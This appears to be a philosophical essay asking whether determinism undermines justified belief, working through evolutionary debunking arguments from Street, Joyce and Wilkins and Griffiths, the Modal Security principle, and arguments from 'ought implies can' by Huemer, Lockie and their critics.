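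This result depends on treating every assignment as equally likely, including those in which three litres of water are healthy, four are deadly and five are healthy again. The paper defends this as the only unbiased way to count, and challenges critics to explain why natural selection would favour a different one. The explanation may have more to do with physics than with selection, because small changes in temperature or water usually make small differences to an animal's body, so most of the jumbled assignments would never occur.

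Hoffman is right that more of a resource is not always better. Too little water and too much can be equally bad, so an animal that perceived only how good a place was for staying put could not tell a drought from a flood. But it may have to dig for water in one case and climb a hill in the other. An animal with several things to do needs to distinguish states that are equally good or bad for one of them. Angelucci and colleagues make a similar point about changing environments in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. In their model, picking up information that seems useless at the moment increases an animal's fitness up to a point, even when it can store no more information than its competitors. They conclude that an animal with at least partly accurate vision would generally do better.

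In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash quote a critic's objection that if a tiger is charging at you, "truth works in the service of fitness". They hold that something in reality triggers the perception of a dangerous animal, but that it almost certainly doesn't resemble one. Even if that were so, people would still be right about when to run, though wrong about what they were running from. This is another case of a belief that matches the structure of the world but not its nature, and the models give no reason to think the mismatch must be so extreme.

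Hoffman's conclusion also casts doubt on his premises. Evolution is a theory about organisms that live and die in space and time, which he says are features of our desktop. He might keep only an abstract version, in which unspecified things vary, get copied and compete. But the evidence for evolution consists of fossils, bones and living animals, and it is unclear how much of that evidence would remain if none of these resembled anything real.

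### Does any of this depend on determinism?

Plantinga doesn't mention determinism in his argument, which is directed against naturalism. A naturalist who thinks that mutations happen by pure chance and that people have free will faces the same question about whether selection favours true beliefs. Fitelson and Sober assume that evolution involves chance, but their criticisms would apply equally if it didn't. Conversely, a determinist who believes in God can say that God arranged the first moment of the universe so that reliable minds would eventually develop. Plantinga's argument gives such a person no reason to doubt that their mind is reliable.

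Determinism does affect how we should interpret the probability in step 1. In a deterministic world, the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature settled whether human faculties would be reliable. Someone who knew both in full could work out whether our faculties are reliable, and would have no use for a figure like 0.41. A determinist should therefore read P(R | N&E) as a measure of how strongly evolution and naturalism alone support the claim that they are. These two general claims leave out nearly everything about our actual history, including which animals survived and what their brains were like. A low figure would mean that we can infer little from them, not that our ancestors had only a slim chance of ending up with good brains.

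The evolutionary defence also doesn't require determinism. Selection can improve brains only if their structure affects behaviour fairly regularly and offspring inherit that structure. Strict laws would provide this regularity, but so would laws that made each effect very likely. Selection would be less able to improve brains that often reached their judgements at random, so a libertarian who wants evolution to explain our reliability has to hold that chance plays little part in everyday perception and inference.

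## When learning the cause of a belief undermines it

Plantinga asked whether the origin of all our faculties gives us a reason to distrust them. Philosophers more often ask this about a single belief or one family of beliefs, such as moral or religious ones. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of what caused it. Determinists hold that causes determine every belief. If being determined by causes were enough to debunk a belief, determinists could not justify any of theirs.

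Learning what caused a belief does not always undermine it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with White's belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also his reason for holding it, so anyone who told him "You just believe that because you remember the name" would be stating his evidence.

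### The schema and the pill

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, use a general form that the philosopher Guy Kahane gave to these arguments:

1. *Causal premise:* X explains a person's belief that p.
2. *Epistemic premise:* X is an off-track process, meaning that it produces beliefs in a way that is insensitive to whether they are true.
3. So the person's belief that p is unjustified.

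Richard Joyce, a philosopher who has written on the evolution of morality, gives an example of this form. You believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Then you learn for certain that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. The pill explains your belief, and it would have had the same effect if Napoleon had won. Joyce thinks the discovery should shake your confidence even though your belief is true, and it is hard to disagree.

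Philosophers say that the discovery *undermines* your belief, because it gives you a reason to doubt the belief but no evidence that Napoleon won. A trustworthy record of a French victory would be such evidence, and they would say that it *rebuts* your belief. You can make the belief justified again by reading a history of the battle.

Suppose instead that you are looking at a tree. Light from the tree enters your eyes and causes you to believe the tree is there, so the causal premise is true, as it was of the pill. But if the tree had not been there, your eyes would have led you to a different belief, so the epistemic premise is false and the argument fails.

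Determinism implies that the past and the laws of nature explain every belief, so it supplies a causal premise for each one, but not the epistemic premise. The pill and the tree could both affect you in a deterministic world, but only the pill would give you an off-track belief. If instead the pill worked on nine people in ten, and pure chance settled which nine, those nine would have no better grounds for their belief about Waterloo.

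A critic who lets X stand for "the past and the laws of nature" describes the process too broadly to learn much about whether it is on track. Like Lewis's "produced by nature", that description covers both looking at trees and swallowing pills.

### Street's dilemma

The best-known debunking arguments are about morality, and they appeal to natural selection instead of an imaginary pill. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good or what we ought to do hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. On this view, cruelty could be wrong even if everyone would approve of it no matter how much they reflected.

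Street first claims that natural selection has greatly influenced our values. People in very different societies think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Street thinks that selection worked on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, rather than on complete moral judgements, and that these tendencies later shaped what people judged to be right. Wilkins and Griffiths quote a similar thought from Darwin, who wrote that if people grew up in the conditions of hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

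Realists must then say how selection is related to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, Street argues, forming moral judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might reach the truth, but only by luck, and most of our moral judgements would probably be wrong. A realist may answer that people can reflect on their values, much as a sailor can use a compass. Street replies that we can test our values only against other values, which selection influenced too. We can check sight against touch, but on Street's view we have no comparable second source of information about value.

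Another possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one. On the simpler one, parents who thought they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. This hypothesis doesn't need independent moral truths. It also explains why we tend to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group, a tendency few realists would call a perception of moral truth.

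Street accepts that selection made us good at noticing fires and predators. A creature that overlooks a fire may burn to death, but overlooking an irreducibly moral truth carries no similar danger. So Street's argument, unlike Plantinga's, does not rest on a general distrust of evolved minds. She does not conclude that all moral judgements are false, either. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, as antirealists think, it is no surprise that the attitudes selection gave us often agree with them.

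Realists have answered both halves of the dilemma. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to the idea that our attitudes track moral facts are flawed. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's realism needs no tracking relation and so escapes Street's version of the dilemma, but faces another.

### Joyce's two worlds

Joyce uses evolution to attack the justification of moral beliefs, whereas Street uses it to attack realism. In a 2001 passage, Joyce imagines one world that contains real moral requirements and another that contains none. Natural selection would dispose people in both worlds to judge that such requirements exist. Joyce infers that the truth of these judgements does not contribute to their usefulness.

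Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, point out that this comparison would count against perception too. As Nozick observed, if there had been no truths of ordinary perception at all, we would still have believed that we had hands. To test your belief about a tree, we ask only what you would have believed if *that tree* had been missing. The matching question about morality is what you would have believed if a particular act had not been wrong. Suppose you think a man did wrong by kicking a dog. If his act had not been wrong, something else about it would have been different (perhaps the dog would have been a toy), and you would not have condemned him.

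This reply assumes that it really is wrong to kick dogs for no reason. Joyce would object that we have no right to assume this while our moral beliefs are in question. But we also rely on beliefs about light and eyes when we explain why sight is reliable, so Joyce needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. Street offers one. The fact that a predator is near helps explain why it was useful to believe so, but moral facts don't seem to help explain why moral beliefs were useful.

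### Does selection explain any one person's beliefs?

In *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Louise Hanson questions the causal premise that natural selection explains our moral beliefs. The premise can be read in two ways, and Hanson thinks the first reading is plausible but irrelevant to justification, while the second would be relevant but is false.

In an example of White's, Adam checks his guests at the door and admits only those who hold a certain belief. His check explains why everyone at the party holds the belief, but it did not give the belief to any of them, and some may have excellent evidence for it. Similarly, selection may explain why the human population is made up of people with certain moral tendencies without explaining why any one of them has those tendencies.

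Arjomand (2026), in *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, replies that selection helped cause each person's moral beliefs, rather than only determining which kinds of people exist. Unlike Adam's guests, who formed their belief before they reached the door, a child inherits tendencies from ancestors who survived partly because of those tendencies. Arjomand concludes that the evolutionary facts do threaten our moral knowledge.

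Determinism doesn't settle this dispute. It implies that the whole past fixed each person's moral beliefs, but it leaves open which parts made the difference. To debunk a person's moral belief, one needs to know that natural selection pushed her towards it and that nothing else in her history, such as an argument she read and understood, connected it with the truth.

### The Milvian bridge

Griffiths and Wilkins (2010), in *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?*, offer a simple reply to evolutionary doubts about belief. They argue that in some domains, the truth of beliefs is connected with evolutionary success. In their later chapter, they call such a connection a Milvian bridge, after the battle Constantine won in AD 312. Christian tradition held that he won because his religious beliefs were true.

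*Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* (Boucher, 2020) describes the opponents of Wilkins and Griffiths as thinking that selection equips us with useful beliefs rather than true ones. Wilkins and Griffiths say that this contrast is confused, and use frogs to explain why. Most frogs call to each other, but some that live beside noisy streams wave a leg instead. A biologist can ask whether selection favoured waving because it is quiet or because noise doesn't drown it out. It would make no sense to ask whether selection favoured waving for getting through the noise or for increasing fitness, since waving increased fitness by getting through the noise. Wilkins and Griffiths think that forming true beliefs is likewise one way of increasing fitness. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, so it must do something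 valuable, and they find it hard to see what its basic function could be except to track truth.

This defends everyday beliefs about nearby objects. Our ancestors gained nothing from knowing calculus, so scientific beliefs need an indirect defence. People can use their evolved abilities to check an instrument or method, then use it to discover things their ancestors had no need to know.

Wilkins and Griffiths find no such bridge for moral beliefs, if these are about independent moral facts. They regard this as an argument against strong forms of moral realism, since moral truth may not depend on such facts. Religious beliefs are the most vulnerable to debunking. On one leading theory, people have a mechanism for detecting agents that is triggered too easily, much as a bird may mistake a harmless bird overhead for a hawk. The mechanism would then produce belief in gods whether or not any existed.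 But Wilkins and Griffiths add that debunking a belief does not disprove it, and that independent reasons for a religious belief would keep their force.

Natural selection did not directly favour true beliefs about determinism, since being right about it never helped anyone escape a predator. A determinist has to defend the belief indirectly, by pointing to physics, which so far leaves the question open. This is a good reason for caution about both determinism and its denial, but not for doubting everyday perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a tree outside.

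### What makes a process off-track?

Kahane's schema needs an account of what makes a process off-track. Joyce usually appeals to sensitivity (whether the person would still have held the belief if it had been false), and others appeal to safety (whether the person could easily have been wrong). A third group asks whether the fact the belief is about helps to explain why the person holds it.

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle that combines sensitivity and safety. They call it Modal Security:

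*If evidence undermines our belief that p, then it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe.*

The principle explains some clear cases. If you learn that you took a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either p or its opposite, you learn that you could easily have been wrong about p. If you learn that vanity would have made you think you were a good driver even if you drove badly, you learn that your belief is insensitive.

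If you learn only that earlier conditions fixed your belief, you have not learned that you would have held it even if it had been false, or that you could easily have been wrong. By this principle, the discovery does not undermine the belief.

The principle does not imply the converse, that every reason to doubt a belief's safety undermines the belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine learning that a mad scientist rolled a die, which landed on six, and would have put your brain in a vat if it had landed on any other number. You could easily have been deceived about having hands, but you weren't, and you need not stop believing you have them.

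### Truths that could not have been false

Sensitivity is an awkward test for mathematical beliefs. We can't easily ask what someone would have believed if 7 had not been prime, because 7 is necessarily prime. On the standard treatment of such conditionals, every belief in a necessary truth counts as sensitive, however poor the grounds for it.

Safety does better if we also consider similar questions. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe Jan, who uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. He learns that it was stuck on "prime" for the last ten numbers, all of which are necessarily prime. The stuck machine could not easily have given another answer, so it could not easily have been wrong about those numbers. Jan should still stop relying on it, because he could easily have entered 91, which is not prime, and the machine would have called it prime too.

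Clarke-Doane and Baras then consider a "maximally deterministic" case, designed to rule out any possibility of error. In every possible situation, Aya consults a computer and gets the same answers, all of them correct. She then receives evidence that the computer has been generating numbers at random. Some philosophers feel that her beliefs still lose their justification. Clarke-Doane and Baras doubt that the case makes sense, because a machine that gives correct answers in every possible situation does not seem to be a random number generator. If Aya had good evidence that it was one, she would have evidence that its answers could easily have been false.

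Determinism does not put anyone in Aya's position, because it fixes what you believe given the actual past, whereas Aya's beliefs would be the same whatever the past had been. Firmly fixed beliefs about necessary truths can even be an advantage. If a woman's education has made it almost impossible for her to get 7 times 13 wrong, she is in less danger of error than someone who might give any of several answers.

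Clarke-Doane and Baras use the same reasoning to defend moral realism. Realists usually think that basic moral principles are necessary truths, because two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If evolution made it inevitable that we would accept certain principles, and those principles are true, we could not easily have been wrong about them. So learning that evolution explains our moral beliefs gives us no reason to doubt that those beliefs are safe.

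### Facts that explain nothing

Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, think this defence fails. The debunker they describe claims that moral facts explain none of our moral beliefs, and that someone who learns this is no longer justified in holding those beliefs.

A realist who replies that moral beliefs are safe has to rely on some of them. Suppose Dan believes that promises create obligations. He thinks this belief is safe because promises *necessarily* create obligations and evolution gave him a firm tendency to think so. But his claim that promises necessarily create obligations is a moral belief too. If the debunker has undermined it, Dan has also lost his reason for thinking that his original belief is safe. Korman and Locke say that defeat "trickles up", and that a modest version of Modal Security therefore doesn't block the debunker.

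A stricter version might require evidence that the belief is *unsafe*. Korman and Locke reject this with a case adapted from Clarke-Doane and Baras. Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and she believes him because Ben vouches for him. Then Cas, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda has no evidence that Abe is unreliable, but she should stop believing what he told her about worms.

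A critic of determinism might try to copy the first of these arguments. If determinism undermines all our beliefs, it also undermines our belief that they are safe, so the determinist can't use their safety in reply. That is correct, but the critic first needs a reason to think that determinism undermines our beliefs. In the moral case, the reason is the claim that moral facts explain none of our moral beliefs. Determinism doesn't imply that trees explain none of our beliefs about trees, because the tree was part of the past that produced your belief and is therefore part of the explanation.

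Logic and mathematics are harder cases for anyone who requires an explanatory link between a belief and the fact believed. Numbers don't causally affect the brain, and it is unclear how the fact that 7 is prime could help explain why anyone believes it. A test that requires a causal link therefore threatens all mathematical beliefs, but one that requires only a logical link is too easy to pass. Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that a truth of logic follows from every explanation, including the explanation of why a man believes it, though he may believe it only because an authority flipped a coin to decide what to tell him. They suspect that a missing link worries us because it is a sign of unreliability in ordinary cases, such as hallucinating a glass of water.

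The tests give roughly these results:

| Belief | Sensitive? | Safe? | Does the fact help to explain the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a tree in front of you | Yes | Yes, in ordinary conditions | Yes, through light and the eyes |
| A law of logic | Trivially | Yes, if the method also gets similar questions right | Disputed |
| 7 is prime | Trivially | Yes, if the method also gets similar questions right | Disputed, since numbers cause nothing |
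| A basic moral principle, as realists understand it | Trivially, if true | Yes, if it is true and we could not easily have accepted a false one | No, according to debunkers |
| Determinism | Probably not | Doubtful | Only weakly, if true |

The belief in determinism is probably not sensitive, for the reason seen earlier with the rival versions of quantum mechanics. This may not matter much, since Korman and Locke report that nearly all epistemologists now think sensitivity unimportant. The belief's safety is also doubtful, because philosophers who use much the same methods reach opposite answers to questions like whether determinism is true. As for the explanatory link, if determinism is true, deterministic laws produced the belief in it. But they also produced every denial of it, and slightly indeterministic laws could have produced the belief just as well.

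The cause of a libertarian's belief in free will gives it little more support. She may have freely chosen to accept it, and her freedom would then be part of why she believes it. But as Lequyer saw, a free person can also choose to deny freedom, so this link is no sign that she is right.

### Does debunking spread to everything?

In *Debunking arguments*, Korman lists philosophical debates in which such arguments occur, including those about colour, consciousness, laws of nature, logic, free will and time. With so many beliefs targeted, the debunker may have none left to argue from.

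The problem is clearest with beliefs about reasons. Selection presumably influenced our judgements about what to believe as well as what to do. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response to Street, that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Many philosophers find that result absurd. They can accept that what you ought to do depends partly on your attitudes, but not that your attitudes determine whether fossils are evidence of extinct animals. Street is willing to extend antirealism to reasons for belief.

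The debunker's principle may also undermine itself. Suppose someone holds that we should give up any belief we would have held even if it were false. This is an abstract claim about justification, and whether it is true makes no difference to what happens in the world. So its supporters would presumably have accepted it even if it were false, and by their own standard they should give it up. A critic who uses such a principle against determinism has the same problem, whether or not determinism is true.

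White argues that debunkers expect too much from explanations of a belief that leave out the fact believed. People seldom treat their own belief that p as additional evidence for p. If they did, they would lose that evidence on learning that something unrelated to p explained the belief. But a woman who thinks it rained last night cites the puddles as evidence, not her own belief. Learning that processes in her brain completely explain her belief does not weaken the evidence from the puddles.

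White's point doesn't save the belief of the person who took Joyce's pill, because that person never had evidence like the puddles. But it helps explain why learning the cause of a belief doesn't undermine it when the person's evidence was part of that cause.

Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* examines the claim that we have no reason to think evolutionary forces would track independent truths about value. This might mean that we can't show our moral judgements to be reliable without relying on some of them. But we can't show that our senses are reliable without relying on them either, so a debunker who demands such independent support will end up doubting everything. The claim might instead mean that we have good reason to think our moral judgements are mistaken. That would be a more serious charge, but to support it debunkers need some idea of what the moral truth is, because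 otherwise they can't tell that selection led us away from it.

Jordan complained that nothing assures determinists that the causes of their beliefs fit the facts. Vavova's distinction applies here too, because lacking that assurance is different from having evidence of error. Someone who discovers Joyce's pill knows enough about pills and battles to see that the pill has nothing to do with the battle, but learning only that determinism is true reveals nothing similar about one's own beliefs.

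### When to lower your confidence

Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* proposes that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief sometimes undermines it, but only when it gives us evidence that we are mistaken. This separates cases that look alike. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* notes that a Mormon's faith may seem doubtful once we learn how much it owes to a Mormon upbringing. But your belief that the earth is round is not cast into doubt by the fact that you would have believed it is flat if flat-earthers had raised you. You have evidence from photographs, time zones and the experience of sailors, which does not depend on what your parents believed.

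White takes a harder case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Philosophers trained at Oxford tended to believe that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean, while those trained at Harvard tended to deny it. Both groups could give arguments. Suppose that the groups are equally large and equally able, and that everyone adopts the view that prevails where they trained. Since one view is true and the other false, exactly half of these philosophers are right. A philosopher who learns this about her own belief learns that the process that produced it was no more reliable than tossing a coin.

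She examined the arguments herself, but so did the people at the other university, and her training may have influenced which arguments impressed her. She therefore has a reason to lower her confidence, and it would be just as good a reason if her training had only made her belief likely instead of fixing it.

Many determinists may be in her position. If a man became a determinist because his favourite teacher was one, and he knows equally careful people who had libertarian teachers and became libertarians, he should be less sure that determinism is true, and they should be less sure that it is false, for the same reason. None of them needs to doubt that 7 is prime or that there is a tree outside, because nothing they have learned suggests that people are often wrong about such things.

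## Whether justified belief requires being able to think otherwise

Suppose someone tells the determinist with the persuasive teacher that he *should* be less sure of determinism. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. A doctor has no duty to sit at two bedsides at once. If determinism is true, it seems that a man who is certain of it cannot be less certain at that moment, so it is hard to see how he ought to be.

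Several philosophers argue that determined beliefs cannot be justified, even if a determined mind is as reliable as a good thermometer. They say that to justify a belief is to show that people ought to hold it, and that in a deterministic world there is nothing anybody ought to believe.

### The rule of simplicity

Boyle and colleagues rejected James Jordan's argument because it assumed what it had to prove, and then offered one of their own. They use "determinism" for any theory that explains how human actions begin in the same way as it explains other natural events. Such a theory could be true in a world where some things happen by chance. But it must treat as mistaken the common belief that, when we choose, several options are really open and it is up to us which one we take. Their argument has six steps:

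1. Determinism is a hypothesis that explains our experience of choosing without supposing that the experience is accurate. A determinist will tell anyone who takes the experience at face value that he is adding a factor nobody needs. So the determinist relies on a rule of simplicity, such as Ockham's razor, which forbids needless additions to a theory.
2. This rule is a norm. It concerns how people ought to explain things.
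3. A norm differs from a statement of fact. "If scientists have reached their goal, they have followed Ockham's razor" states a connection. "If you want to reach that goal, you ought to follow Ockham's razor" makes a demand, which people can ignore.
4. Drawing this distinction does not assume that anyone is free. Determinists may explain norms in their own way, perhaps as exhortations that have causes like everything else. But then earlier conditions produce both the determinist's "you ought to accept determinism" and the opponent's "you ought to reject it", and the determinist has no way to exclude the opponent's position.
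5. The rule of simplicity depends on a more general norm, that one ought to take the means one's ends require. This norm applies whatever a person's ends are, so in that respect it is unconditional.
6. People sometimes follow this norm and sometimes don't. Something must account for the difference, and it can't be causal determination, because that would eliminate the norm. It must be free choice. So anyone who argues for determinism relies on a norm that implies that people can choose freely, and determinism is false.

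Boyle and colleagues compare determinism to the sentence "I can't utter a sentence in English", which anyone who says it proves false. They claim to have shown only that someone *can* choose freely, not that anyone ever has. Similarly, a sleeping man who mumbles "No" when asked whether he can respond to a question has shown that he can, though he may still be asleep.

Step 4 depends on what it takes to exclude a position. Boyle and colleagues say that if norms are just effects of earlier conditions, a determinist could exclude a rival view only by preventing people from stating it. But suppose a car won't start, and one mechanic blames the battery while another blames the fuel pump. They fit a new battery and the car starts. Both mechanics' opinions had causes, and nothing stops the second from repeating his, but everyone now has a good reason to reject it. Boyle and colleagues expect determinists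 to say that their evidence is superior, and reply that an opponent can always propose a different account of "superior". An opponent can always do so, but that account may be a bad one.

Step 6 is no stronger. A baker who wants his bread to rise ought to use yeast. That advice was still good if causes made him forget it, because bread without yeast stays flat. The principle that "ought" implies "can" may seem to make determinism a threat to a different claim, that he ought to have remembered the yeast when he was unable to. Boyle and colleagues don't state that principle as a premise.

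### Huemer's short proof

The American philosopher Michael Huemer does state it. He thought of his argument as a college student, and journals rejected it about fifteen times before a short version appeared in a book in 2009. It is directed at hard determinists, who hold that a person can only ever do one thing:

1. We should believe only the truth.
2. If a person should do something, he or she can do it.
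3. If determinism is true, then whatever a person can do, he or she does.
4. So if determinism is true, people do everything they should do.
5. So if determinism is true, we believe only the truth.
6. Huemer believes that he has free will.
7. So if determinism is true, Huemer has free will.
8. Hard determinism implies that he doesn't. So it is false.

A determinist may reject premise 1 by saying that nobody "should" do anything. Huemer replies that people could dismiss any valid argument this way, by denying its conclusion and inferring that a premise must be false. His reason for premise 1 doesn't mention free will. He thinks that anyone who reasons about any question presupposes that we should avoid error.

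Others say that the "should" of belief is different from the moral "should". Huemer replies that nobody should do the impossible, in any sense of the word. He will accept a critic's preferred wording that we should believe only what the evidence best supports. Then, if determinism is true, the evidence best supports belief in free will, which determinists would not welcome. He also considers the objection that we can't control our beliefs. You can't make yourself believe that you are a giraffe, but he thinks this shows only that you can't believe something against conclusive evidence. You may still be able to refrain from believing what is false or unjustified.

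The proof is valid, but it would work equally well with any false belief in place of Huemer's belief in free will. Suppose a man thinks that people on the moon can see the Great Wall of China. Premises 1 and 2 imply that he could have avoided this mistake. If determinism were true, he would therefore have avoided it, and since he didn't, determinism is false. So the proof depends on the claim that people who make mistakes could always have avoided them.

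Premise 1 is easier to doubt than it first looks. In one sense, a clock should show the right time even if it is broken and can't. If "we should believe only the truth" sets a standard of this kind, premise 1 is plausible but premise 2 is false. If it states a duty, premise 2 is plausible but premise 1 is doubtful. A woman who reads a misprinted train time in a timetable that has always been right believes something false, but it is hard to see what duty she has neglected. Huemer's alternative premise, that we should follow the evidence, more plausibly states a duty. But a hard determinist who accepts both that premise and "ought implies can" would have to say that everyone always follows the evidence, which is plainly untrue.

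In *Destinism*, Fischer (2022) discusses a similar argument, from a philosopher called Bailey, as a puzzle. It concerns a doctrine that implies that whatever can be done is done. This doctrine follows if determinism is both true and incompatible with free will. Fischer reads Bailey as challenging anyone who accepts the doctrine to say which of several very plausible assumptions is false.

### Lockie and the careless detective

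Robert Lockie's 2018 book *Free Will and Epistemology* contains the fullest recent defence of the argument from duty. According to Stephen Kearns's review, Lockie thinks that knowledge depends on external conditions and does not require free agency, but that justification does, because it consists in having done one's duty as a thinker.

Lockie's main example is a lazy and conceited detective who has flattered his way into leading a murder investigation. He seals the crime scene too late, contaminates the DNA evidence, fails to track down witness statements, and doesn't carefully study the ones he has. He ends up sincerely convinced that a certain suspect did it. Lockie says that the detective is unjustified in believing this because of how he conducted the inquiry, even if he had no control over the last step of forming the belief.

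Zanetti, in *Determinism and Judgment*, sets out Lockie's argument in five premises. "Justified" here means having met one's duties as a thinker:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise.
2. A thinker is unjustified only if able to reason otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is unjustified.
4. If nobody is unjustified, nobody is justified either.
5. If nobody is ever justified, nobody is justified in believing determinism.

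It follows that if determinism is true, nobody is justified in believing it. Premise 2 comes from "ought implies can", since the detective neglected a duty only if he could have fulfilled it. Lockie supports premise 4 by saying that someone who couldn't make sense of a thing's *not* being red couldn't use the word "red" either.

Kearns points out that determinism could be true even if this conclusion is correct. Zanetti reads Lockie as making a more modest claim, that we have to *presuppose* our freedom whenever we think. Lockie's view of knowledge limits the argument further. If knowledge doesn't require free agency, a determined mind might still know a great deal, perhaps even that determinism is true, without being able to say that it had reasoned as it ought.

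A reader of Lockie's blog post *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, which summarises the book, raised the familiar example of the calculator, which is deterministic but accurate. Lockie can accept the example, because being accurate is not the same as having done one's duty.

### Duties for people who can't choose their beliefs

The American philosopher William Alston raised a more serious problem in 1988. He argued that we could have duties to believe things only if we had direct voluntary control over our beliefs, and that we don't have it. If someone offered you a million pounds to believe you were in Peru, you might say you believed it, but you couldn't make yourself believe it. If Alston is right, justification can't consist in believing what we have a duty to believe, whether or not determinism is true.

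Lockie agrees that we have no direct control over our beliefs, but he argues that our duties concern the inquiry that leads to them. The detective couldn't simply decide to believe the suspect was innocent, but he could have sealed the room, reread the statements and put off his verdict. Lockie thinks all these duties come from a single duty to aim at truth and avoid error, which a careful investigator fulfills even if he reaches a false conclusion.

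Lockie reviews psychological research on executive functions to show that we have enough control for such duties. Kearns's list of these functions includes directing attention, setting goals, planning, resisting distraction, switching between tasks, and monitoring one's own thinking. Lockie contrasts this slow and mostly conscious thinking with the fast, automatic kind that many philosophers of mind have emphasised.

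This is a good answer to Alston. The detective's failings are failings of conduct, and we would criticise him for them even if his final belief was involuntary. The answer does narrow the argument, which no longer covers someone who sees a tree in front of her, because she hasn't conducted an inquiry. But most determinists reached their view by thinking, so the argument still covers them.

The research gives less support to the libertarian part of Lockie's view. It shows that people can direct their attention and resist distraction, but not that earlier causes leave open whether they will. A brain in a deterministic world could have all these executive functions, so Lockie still needs "ought implies can" to argue from control over thinking to the falsity of determinism.

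### Able to, or able not to?

Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu examined that principle in a 2019 special issue of a journal, also called *Free Will and Epistemology*. They grant almost everything that Lockie wants: that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise, that "ought" implies "can" in the same strong sense of "can", and that nobody can justify a claim without being able to respond to the duties of a thinker. They then ask what follows for a woman who has concluded that determinism is true:

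- If determinism is true, she could not have concluded otherwise.
- So it is not the case that she ought to have concluded otherwise.
- So she could not have had an adequate rational basis for concluding otherwise.

The determinist can accept that she lacks adequate grounds for the opposite conclusion, since the same is true of anyone with decisive grounds for a conclusion. Lockie needs to show that she has no basis for the conclusion she *did* reach. "Ought implies can" doesn't imply that, because she was obviously able to reach it.

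Elzein and Pernu argue that to get further, Lockie needs another principle, that "ought" implies "able *not* to". This means that a person has a duty to do something only if they can also avoid doing it. Lockie could instead say that people have duties only where they are responsible for what they do, and that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, but this amounts to the same principle.

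Elzein and Pernu think that the extra principle is false. Even if you are unable to hold your hand in a flame for five minutes, you still ought not to, because it would injure you. Similarly, if you can't help believing that 1 + 1 = 2, your grounds for believing it are no worse. They remark that it would be odd if we lost our justification for believing a truth because nobody could doubt it.

They also explain why people find one principle much more attractive than the other. It is unreasonable to demand the impossible of someone, but not to demand what a person is bound to do anyway, especially if the person will do it *because* there is good reason to. You may be unable to leave your hand in a flame, but pulling it out is still a good idea.

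This also bears on premise 4. In reply to Lockie's comparison with "red", Elzein and Pernu argue that we can understand a word by thinking about situations that never occur. Even if determinism is true, we can imagine a world in which people fail in their duties, and so understand what it would be to be unjustified. In any case, a thinker mainly has to tell strong evidence from weak evidence. A person might do this very well and yet be unable to believe anything on weak evidence.

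Panagiotou (2020), in *A rationalist argument for libertarian free will*, argues that on certain presuppositions nobody can think and act in the light of reasons without being able to do otherwise. Anyone who defends this view has to explain what is missing when a competent adult believes that 1 + 1 = 2 because she understands it, even though she can't help seeing that it is true.

Elzein and Pernu's reply leaves us with a strange, though not contradictory, view of duty. Suppose the careless detective has a careful colleague with the same training. If determinism is true and "ought" implies "can" in the strong sense, he had no duty to be careful, because he couldn't have been. His colleague was careful, so she could be, and she may have had the duty he lacked. On this view, everyone who has a duty fulfils it.

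### What free will sceptics have to give up

Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette, writing in the same special issue, says that such a view would make sense only for a saint. Chevarie-Cossette simplifies Lockie's argument and directs it at free will sceptics, who deny that anyone has free will. (Hard determinists are free will sceptics, but some sceptics think that free will would be impossible even if determinism were false.) The argument applies to those who base their scepticism on the claim that nobody can ever do otherwise:

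1. If nobody can do or believe otherwise, nobody has any obligations.
2. If there are no obligations, nobody believes anything irrationally.
3. If nobody believes anything irrationally, nobody believes anything rationally.

So if nobody can do otherwise, nobody rationally believes free will scepticism. Premise 3 rests on the idea that "rational" and "irrational" apply to the same sorts of beings. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that if no thinker could ever be irrational, thinkers would be like a table, which is neither rational nor irrational. Rationality would exist without irrationality only in an ideal world. The premise doesn't require each rational believer to be capable of irrationality about the same question. Most of us couldn't disbelieve that 2 + 2 = 4, and we are still rational to believe it.

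Sceptics could reply that obligations to *believe*, unlike other obligations, don't require an ability to do otherwise, because we don't control our beliefs. Chevarie-Cossette answers that the sceptics also think we can't act otherwise, so by the same reasoning they would have to say that moral obligations don't require that ability either.

Another way is to treat a thinker's obligations like those of a job. A dean who misses a meeting because of a car accident has failed a professional obligation, though he has an excellent excuse. Similarly, a man who can't stop believing contradictions is surely irrational. Chevarie-Cossette resists the comparison with jobs and etiquette because being in touch with the truth seems to matter for its own sake. He therefore sees no good reason to treat moral obligations differently from a thinker's.

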